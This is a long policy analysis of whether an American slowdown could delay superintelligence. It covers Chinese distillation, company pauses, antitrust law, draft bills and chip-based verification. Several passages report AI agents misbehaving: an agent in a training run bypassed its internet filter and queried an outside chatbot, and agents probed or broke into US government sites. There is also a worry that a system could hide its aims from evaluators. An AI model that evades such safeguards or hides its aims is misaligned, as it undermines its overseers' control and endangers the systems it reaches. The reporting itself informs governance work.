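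Both accusers compete with these companies, and their accusations do not show how much of a model's ability came from copying. The Kimi K3 test offers weak evidence on that question. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why the model did so poorly at exploiting software. A model trained on another model's answers learns little about tasks the other model refuses to do, and American companies train their public models to refuse many requests for cyberattacks. If so, Chinese models may be furthest behind in the skills that American companies restrict most.

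Chinese developers also learn from published methods, and they can work out some unpublished ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which it had trained to think through a problem before answering, but it did not explain the training in detail. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and described how it had trained it. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored between o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and the full o1 of December 2024. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Even if DeepSeek did not do this, it had the advantage of knowing that the approach worked.

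Chinese companies also depend on American-designed chips, but a slowdown would not necessarily reduce that dependence. If American companies trained less, Nvidia would have more chips to sell elsewhere, and only export controls would keep them from China. Stealing model weights would help a follower most quickly, since it could run the stolen model at once. To go further, it would still need its own researchers and chips, unless the stolen model could do most of the research.

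Slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese developers most if those developers relied on copying new American models. The effect might take months to appear, because if American companies stopped training but kept selling their existing models, Chinese developers could continue to distil those models until they caught up. If American companies kept training and only delayed releases, Chinese developers would have less to copy, but American companies could reach superintelligence just as soon.

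### What an American slowdown would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months, because the nearest Chinese company would need about that long to catch up. They expect that a deal between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would last until the next-closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. They cite a source for these numbers rather than calculating them. The six-month estimate is close to the measured lag of about seven months.

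The second is harder to check. On Epoch AI's index, the French model Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, a level that OpenAI's o1-mini had passed eight months earlier. But the score's margin of error was so wide that Mistral could have been more than two years behind. Like the Chinese companies, Mistral might have had trouble going beyond the models it was following.

Both estimates concern the time until others reach today's frontier. The delay to superintelligence also depends on how fast they go from there. Suppose that superintelligence is D months away at the present American pace and that the nearest Chinese company is L months behind. If every American company stops, the Chinese company needs L months to reach the present American level. It then continues at a fraction k of the old American pace, because it has nobody left to copy. If nobody else gets there first,

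delay = L + D · (1/k − 1)

With L at 7 months and D at 36, the results are:

| Chinese pace without an American leader, compared with the old American pace | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 110% | About 4 months |
| 100% | 7 months |
| 80% | 16 months |
| 50% | 43 months |
| No progress beyond copying | As long as American companies hold back |

The scenario in the first row could occur if researchers, customers and investors moved from American companies to Chinese ones. Chinese theft of the best American model weights on the first day would shorten every delay by up to seven months, because the thief would not have to catch up.

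If American companies slowed to half speed, they would need 72 months instead of 36. A Chinese company that could only copy them could not overtake them, so the world would gain three years. But a Chinese company that could innovate at the old American pace would finish after 43 months, and the world would gain only seven months.

Nobody has measured k. R1 and the low training costs of Chinese models suggest it is well above zero, and the shortage of chips suggests it is below one. If superintelligence is three years away, an American halt might therefore delay it by between just over seven months and a few years. That is a longer delay than Scher and colleagues expect, but it depends on the Chinese government not responding with a large programme of its own.

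The closer superintelligence is, the less the United States gains by slowing a company that relies on copying. If superintelligence were only six months away, a Chinese company working at half the old American pace would reach it 13 months after its American rivals would have, instead of 43. The United States would then gain little beyond its existing lead, even if the Chinese company had learned most of what it knew by copying.

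## Whether competing companies can slow down

An American slowdown would have to hold back companies that are only a few months apart in their progress and compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. Several of their leaders say they fear what they are building, but no American law limits how fast they can improve their models. Their restraint in 2026 was therefore mostly voluntary, and it gives some idea of how much companies can hold back while competing.

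### Why a worried company keeps building

Amodei runs Anthropic because he thinks a careful company at the frontier can make its rivals more careful, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and it uses its reputation to attract staff. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do this.

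He admits that this works best for the leading company, which also speeds up everyone else. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that its own safety standards are still far too low. The commentator Liron Shapira, quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), adds that a safety-minded company makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

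Staying at the frontier also takes a lot of money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, the largest initial share sale on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors are allowed to weigh its mission against profit, but shareholders who dislike the result can sell their shares.

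Employees can make it harder or easier for a company to slow down. Many researchers want to work on the most capable models, and a company that stopped developing them might lose those researchers to one that continued. But more than a thousand employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July, asking the US government for help instead of asking their employers to slow down alone.

Customers might also leave, though not necessarily for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* expects a slowdown to cost American developers revenue that their Chinese competitors would not automatically gain. It also points out that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power, so a developer that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect. If it moves a share f from capability work to safety while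 effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it falls behind its old schedule by

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − f)) ÷ ln(g)

With g at 4, as in the earlier example of overhang, moving a fifth of its computing power delays a company by about two months, and moving half delays it by six. The delay stays constant as long as the share does. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival could move a fifth and stay ahead, but it would fall behind if it moved half. The formula leaves out recursive self-improvement, which could make the delay grow.

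### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

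Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead", Futurism reports. Anthropic's new policy reflects the same reasoning. In it, the company writes that the risks to society "depend on the actions of many developers" and recommends steps the whole industry would have to take to keep those risks low.

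Kaplan is right that if one company halted, it would delay superintelligence only by the length of its lead. But under the exception, the promise doesn't apply in a close race, which is when formal models predict that developers will cut the most corners on safety. The exception also makes the promise hard to rely on, because Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic should stop building larger models and campaign for a pause, but not because its old promise forced it to. It argues that a forced halt would have looked as if the company had sabotaged itself and then tried to hold others back. It still describes the change in policy as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government.

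In June Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches argues that the company would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse.

### What the companies held back in 2026

The longest delay was to the release of Claude Mythos. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. Delaying a release costs a developer revenue, but it can still start on the next model.

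OpenAI's September pause went further because it stopped training. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI describes the pause as having "a real competitive cost".

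OpenAI had also paused some work in August, as Anthropic had during the summer, and Meta delayed a model.

In its next delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It kept selling its existing models, including Fable 5.2, released on 9 November.

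Outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay because, as Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. But Anthropic had already disclosed the decision in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The blog takes this disclosure as good evidence that Anthropic moved the date, and as a sign that the November announcement was partly publicity.

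Losing six weeks would set Anthropic back further than it would have a year earlier. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, WPXI reports. At that pace, Anthropic would lose as much progress in a complete six-week stop as it would have in a twelve-week stop in 2025. The actual loss is probably smaller, because research can continue before pretraining starts.

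Investors did not seem to regard the delay as a serious loss, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it. The rise does not show that they welcomed the delay, because funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day.

A pause after an incident is weaker evidence of restraint than a delay chosen in advance. OpenAI had to repair its safeguards before it could train safely, and it might have stopped for just as long if it had no rivals. Anthropic could have started training in November and chose not to. Its decision shows that a leading company can delay training for at least six weeks without an emergency or a legal order, but not that it could do so for six months.

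No competitor is known to have matched the delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. But developers had trained that autumn's models earlier, so these releases are weak evidence of whether Google or OpenAI would postpone their next training runs.

Rivals have been quicker to copy less demanding measures. When Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Musk replied "Dario is right", which, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, endorsed no particular policy. The race to the top may therefore work well for practices that require little of a company but poorly for those that slow it down.

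### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had carried out the July break-ins. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

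His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Each company would admit evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The November essay turns the first two steps into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit the models to outside tests and give evaluators access. A government agency could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model to develop its successors.

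Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Amodei's outline would make a wait of 60 to 90 days a legal requirement, and a qualified agency could extend it. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the cycle of self-improvement from getting out of control and give people time to study each model.

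The difference in length matters commercially. Suppose, as before, that each generation takes four months and that work on the next cannot start without the new model's help:

| Wait after each model | Length of one cycle | Generations completed in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 6 |
| 14 days | About 4½ months | 5 |
| 60 days | 6 months | 4 |
| 90 days | 7 months | 3 |

A company could probably survive a 14-day wait that its rivals ignored, but one that waited 90 days alone would soon fall far behind. This is a good reason to require the longer wait by law. The exemption for safety work would need an outside check in either case, since methods that make a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

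Altman and Brockman's proposal of the same day would limit AI capability itself. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. OpenAI would have developers pass the first threshold mainly by showing that people can still monitor their models.

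The two plans differ most over who would set the rules. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's plan relies on standards agreed among companies and gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants legislation because he thinks self-regulation is not enough. Neither plan would stop development. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, the technology's benefits and his belief that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that developers could make AI safe. According to Zvi, Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong.

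### What a voluntary agreement lacks

Companies that agreed to slow down would need a way to deal with any that broke the agreement. Amodei compares his evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at an AI company can report a broken promise, which might embarrass the company or alarm its customers, but cannot order the company to stop.

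Evaluators may also see less than the companies promised. Zvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have given them some access, but not fully employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace shows that even partial access can produce information the public would not otherwise have. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want such estimates for every company.

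The companies also need a common measure of progress. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time to encourage others to do the same, and Amodei has welcomed this as a step towards a shared measure. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable by improving how they reason. OpenAI also calculates its scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

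Antitrust law also makes it harder for competing companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of common technical standards, but they treat an agreement among rivals to limit output as illegal almost automatically. Companies could therefore probably agree on how to test their models, but an agreement to postpone new models by three months would be much legally riskier because it would resemble a limit on output.

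An agreement between AI companies to slow down might violate US antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended their agreement by saying that racing to build superintelligence is dangerous.

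The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge an agreement, although customers could still sue. Congress could exempt agreements on pacing from antitrust law, or impose the delay itself, which would make an agreement unnecessary. Each company can still slow down alone, as Anthropic did, but that kind of slowdown hurts a company most.

### The White House accord and the law

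On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. It could still make a slowdown easier to check, since Amodei counts it as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

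State laws bind companies but do not limit how fast they develop AI either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company that has just raised $81 billion. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* distinguishes the document the company wrote to comply with SB 53 from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Zvi takes this as a warning that companies may write one set of rules to comply with the law and follow another.

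New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models. In June, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that drew on these laws. It would create duties for developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). It would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Their FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. By contrast, Senator Maria Cantwell's October outline relies on standards from a federal agency whose guidance is normally voluntary, according to the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*.

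Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government suspend a model only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. An outside evaluator who found such a threat would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. No other agency could suspend the model's development or use, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

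This draft would do little to slow the industry because it deals with emergencies, whereas the waiting period in Amodei's November essay would apply to every model much more capable than the last. Evaluators would also have to recognise that a threat was imminent, and they might fail to do so if a system hid its aims.

The government has already acted faster under other laws. Anthropic shut off access to two models on 12 June because of a US export control order and restored it on 1 July. But that order affected the use of finished models, and officials would need different powers to stop training.

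### Whether the leaders would benefit

Like Vance and Sacks, others suspect that leading companies want rules that protect their position. The timing of Anthropic's call for a slowdown has encouraged this suspicion. It came on 4 June, days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially for its share sale, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, argues that the leading developers would end up writing the rules themselves. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the calls may be sincere but thinks a slower pace would still be strategically useful to the leading companies.

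Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and some of its lead, and that it asks for rules that would bind it. He opposes exempting companies from liability for harm merely because they have complied with AI legislation. He wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which fits poorly with his position on federal law.

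Albergotti, who covers technology for Semafor, thinks Amodei and his colleagues are sincere. But a sincere executive can still propose a rule that helps his company, so the content of each proposal matters more than the motive. A waiting period would fall hardest on the companies with the most advanced models, and a revenue threshold would exempt most newcomers. A limit on capability would also hurt the leading company initially, because that company would have to stop at the limit while its rivals caught up. The limit would protect established companies from newcomers only after several had reached it.

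The charge is strongest against the parts of Anthropic's draft that set a high bar for intervention and remove state rules, because they would protect every leading company whether or not it slowed down. It applies least to the 60-to-90-day wait, which would delay Anthropic as well as its competitors. Anthropic would benefit from that rule mainly because competitors could no longer overtake it while it waited.

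## Whether limits could be verified and how long they would hold

A government that slows its own companies needs to verify that its rivals are slowing theirs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Even perfect inspection would not make a limit permanent, because algorithms keep improving.

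### Why an agreement would count chips

AI progress depends on computing power, data, algorithms and skilled researchers. Computing power is the easiest to limit because it comes from physical objects that few companies can make. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Developers need thousands of chips to train a leading model, and the chips use a lot of electricity. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 of these chips need roughly 130 megawatts before cooling.

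An algorithm, by contrast, is information, so anyone who has it can copy it in seconds. A researcher who understands it can reproduce it from memory at another company or in another country. Inspectors could keep a list of AI researchers and where they work, but could not easily tell what a small group was working on.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and Belfield set out an early version of the case for controlling AI through chips. They cautioned that some of their ideas still needed basic research and that badly designed controls could harm privacy and centralise power.

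### What inspectors could check

Governments can do some checking without their rival's permission. Harack and colleagues think that satellites and spies can show the broad shape of a country's AI programme, such as its investment in chips and power stations, but rarely what its computers are doing. To find that out, inspectors need the country's cooperation. Each of the main methods catches a different kind of cheating:

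| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and sales records | Missing chips and unexplained sales | What the chips are doing | In part |
| Inspection of data centres | Undeclared chips and tampering at known sites | Unknown sites, and activity between visits | Yes |
| Monitoring of electricity use and network traffic | Training at a site that has declared other work | Anything at unmonitored sites | As research |
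| Reports from the chips themselves | A chip's location or type of work | Chips without the feature, or with broken security | In part, with little testing |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large buildings and power supplies | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Yes, with uneven protection |

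Under a chip registry, inspectors record how many chips each factory makes, follow every sale and compare the total with what they find in data centres. If a factory has made a million chips and inspectors can find only 985,000, the owners have to explain what happened to the other 15,000, some of which will have broken. New chips are the easiest to track because inspectors can start at the factory. For older chips, governments would have to reconstruct the sales from company records.

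Parts of such a system already operate. American rules require exporters to trace who ends up with their chips. Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that rules from January 2026 also require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and prove that those customers do the same for their own customers. But C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds gaps in enforcement and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries.

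Epoch AI estimates that its data, drawn from public information, covered only 10 to 20 percent of the computing power in the world's AI clusters in early 2025, with particularly poor coverage of Chinese companies. A government registry should cover considerably more, because governments can demand records that researchers cannot get.

On-site inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies it as ready to use and notes that nuclear inspectors have long combined it with accounting and remote cameras. However, it takes many people and cannot be continuous. A more demanding audit would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, but nobody can yet carry it out.

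### Telling training from ordinary use

If an agreement bans large training runs but lets companies keep selling their existing models, inspectors have to be able to tell training from customer use. During training, the chips repeatedly change the model's weights and exchange those changes with one another. When customers use a finished model, the weights stay the same, and the chips usually exchange less data. The two can therefore differ in their patterns of electricity use and network traffic.

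The difference between training a model and running it for customers is less clear than it used to be. Developers now do much of their training by having a model produce many answers and rewarding the good ones. While the model produces answers, the chips do almost the same work as they do for customers.

Researchers are testing whether electrical measurements can still reveal training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current flowing into an H200 chip during training, ordinary use and work unrelated to AI. In some of the recordings, training took place during a period declared as ordinary use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also studies such physical signals. But success with one chip in a laboratory would not show that the method works on thousands of chips whose owner is trying to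 deceive inspectors.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering or leaving a data centre instead of measuring individual chips. Inspectors would keep only a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. They could later ask the owner to show that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic.

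They would not have to check every job. If a share u of the jobs broke the rules and inspectors checked n jobs at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be

1 − (1 − u)^n

If 1 percent of jobs broke the limits, 300 reliable checks would find at least one violation about 95 percent of the time. The owner therefore has to open only a small part of its work to inspection, which helps protect commercial and military secrets. Inspectors would still need another way to tell whether the declared work is permitted, for example whether a job described as medical research was also improving a general-purpose model.

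### Chips that report on themselves

Chipmakers could build some of the checks into the hardware. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the proof would be worthless if anyone else obtained that key.

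Under Plan A, the United States and China could use software to stop each other's chips. Alexander notes that this software may not be ready when a deal begins, in which case the two countries would use cruder switches. Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant controls on the chips, but they would start by giving inspectors constant physical access, because they think reliable checks probably require it. As the controls improved, owners could use their chips more freely and inspectors could visit less often.

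### Intelligence and whistleblowers

FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on what companies and governments say about their data centres. Satellites are less useful if developers can spread training over many small sites, which is one reason to track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings.

People inside a project may know things that instruments cannot measure, such as the purpose of a training run. The UN brief recommends protecting whistleblowers and warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks. A large secret project would need many engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. This safeguard is weaker in a country that punishes leaks severely, and many of the people involved might not know what they were helping to build.

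### When verification could be ready

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms might improve quickly. They also assumed that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work.

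A government may refuse inspection because it fears inspectors will learn its secrets. To reduce this risk, Harack and colleagues propose monitoring each data centre with simple equipment designed only for verification. The two sides would also build a separate data centre, which both would inspect down to its hardware and code. It could check secret information from the monitors and release only the result, such as whether a training run had stayed below the limit.

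They are less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, which governments would be reluctant to let others inspect. A limit on training superintelligence would not need such rules if the training took place in data centres.

The five-year estimate is a problem for anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030. *Introducing Plan A* gives a more optimistic estimate of one or two years for the monitoring technology. The plan's initial stop to all training could cover the period before the technology is ready, since inspectors can confirm that a chip is switched off more easily than what it is calculating. Keeping existing models running during that period would require more trust. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

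### How much a covert project could hide

A covert project is AI development hidden from an agreement's inspectors. *Plan A* estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's supplement on covert projects. The supplement estimates with 80 percent confidence that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

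Their median estimate is computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. That would be about 0.75 percent of the world's computing power at the start of 2029, which the scenario puts at the equivalent of about 200 million H100s.

The supplement gives the missing chips as a share of the world's total, but Alexander treats the missing 1.5 percent as a share of China's. If China had 15 percent of the world's computing power, hiding 0.75 percent of the world's total would mean hiding 5 percent of its own. American inspectors would then have missed one Chinese chip in twenty, rather than the one in 67 that Alexander's reading implies.

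Even a small share, such as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could complete about 10²⁸ FLOP of training in three months at half capacity, ten thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft. Under a halt with a low limit, a successful cheater would therefore have the most powerful training project in the world. Under Plan A, legal projects would keep growing and a hidden project would fall further behind, which is one argument for adding chips during a slowdown.

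Hiding so many chips would also be difficult. If they were all H100s, they would need nearly 2 gigawatts of power, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, although newer chips would need less. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute. Alexander cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. Even with AI chips, the largest successful training run spread over separate locations has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier run.

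A comment on behalf of Plan A's authors in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* estimates that a covert project would have about thirty times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. If better algorithms made each FLOP three times as useful every year, the project would need

ln 30 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.1 years

to match the training those companies could do when the deal began. At a fifth of that pace, it would need about 15 years. A hidden project would have fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments, so the slower pace is more plausible, unless it could copy algorithms that others published.

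The same comment estimates a roughly 10 percent chance that a covert project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040. The longer such a project ran, the more likely inspectors would be to find it. If they had a 20 percent chance of discovering it each year, it would have only an 11 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years. An open breakdown of the deal is much more likely than a successful covert project by the comment's estimate, which gives the deal only about even odds of lasting until 2040 in good condition.

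These estimates come from the people who designed the plan. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. It also warns that a hidden project would be much more dangerous if the deal began after AI had automated much of AI research, because the project could start with the systems doing that research.

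A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might cheat by running a project on hidden chips even if the project had little chance of success, since the deal would slow the United States either way. Slowing the United States is a reason for China to sign the deal, but cheating would put that benefit at risk. The objection is strongest if China expects the United States to do little when it finds the chips.

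### How limits on compute age

If better algorithms make each FLOP g times as useful every year, a fixed limit permits ten times as much effective training after

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

years. Estimates of g differ widely. The best-known one comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which examined language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so g was close to 3. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to values of g between about 1.8 and 5.3.

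Aaron Scher of MIRI later obtained values between 16 and 60 using models from 2023 to 2025. He included the later stages of training, which the older study mostly left out, and measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability fell. He warned that his analysis was quick and might contain serious mistakes.

The table shows how a limit would age at these rates, and at a rate of 6, which is slightly above the older study's range:

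| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Tenfold gain under a fixed limit | Hundredfold gain | Limit needed after three years to match 10²⁴ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

MIRI's draft requires approval for training that uses more than a hundredth of the compute at which training is banned. If training became a hundred times more efficient, anyone could therefore train a model without approval that is as capable as one trained at the upper limit today. Lowering the limits would help only for a time. If efficiency improved 16-fold each year, the upper limit after three years would be so low that a single H100 could reach it in about three days, and inspectors would have to monitor individual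 chips.

The higher rates may overstate how quickly a limit would become outdated. Developers who match an existing capability cheaply can learn from the model that reached it first, for example by distillation, but during a halt no stronger models would appear for them to learn from.

A limit on compute could also slow the search for better algorithms. Researchers find many improvements by training models in slightly different ways and comparing the results, so with less compute they can run fewer experiments. Some improvements also help large models much more than small ones, and would be worth little below the limit. If algorithmic progress continued at a fraction v of its old speed, a tenfold gain would take

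t = ln 10 ÷ (v · ln g)

years. One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion claims that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gives no source. If a limit really did cut the pace to a tenth, a tenfold gain would take 21 years at an original rate of 3 and about 8 years at a rate of 16. But no government has ever imposed such a limit, so nobody knows what v would be. Models that companies could still run might also speed up the research by proposing new algorithms and writing the code to test them.

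Computing power is also getting cheaper. Alexander estimates that the price of a given amount falls 30 percent a year. Together with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that would make a given capability about 4.3 times cheaper to train each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in a little over three years, within reach of many universities and small companies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects entirely different kinds of hardware in the 2030s that could run today's leading models on about 20 watts. That is speculative, but a registry of today's AI chips would not cover such machines.

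### What to do about better algorithms

The simplest response is to keep lowering the limit. This requires no control over what researchers say or publish, but it brings more computers under inspection and eventually affects people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. Plan A suggests a milder measure for ordinary computers. If their production seemed likely to double from its present level, governments could cap it through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s.

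Supporters of research restrictions want to slow progress in algorithms. A critic of Plan A in the AI Futures Project's discussion points out that the United States has restricted publication on military radar since the Second World War, which suggests that a government can keep some technical knowledge from spreading for a long time. But radar research could continue in secret, whereas a halt on AI would have to stop the dangerous research altogether. A ban on research would also be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because inspectors would have to rely mostly on interviews and whistleblowers. One of the plan's authors replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to them if they had enough political support and governments could limit the harm.

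A participant in the same discussion guesses that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips, similar to the freeze Davidson proposes, could gain 15 to 30 years. Whether they could depends on how much the shortage would slow research. If superintelligence needed a thousand times more effective training compute than the limit allowed, a fixed limit would last 20 years only if algorithmic progress slowed to about a third of its old pace, using the older estimate that algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year. Using the newer estimate of 16 times a year, progress would have to slow to an eighth of its old pace. The guess is therefore plausible if the older estimate is right, but would require a very sharp slowdown if the newer one is.

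Plan A can tolerate limits that weaken over time because it aims to finish within a decade or two. Supporters of a much longer halt could not accept this weakening, so they would need to restrict research or keep extending inspections to smaller groups of chips. Both would require more intrusive enforcement the longer the halt lasted.

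## Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Inspectors could enter American and Chinese data centres only with both governments' permission. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit how fast anyone develops it.

### What the two governments have agreed

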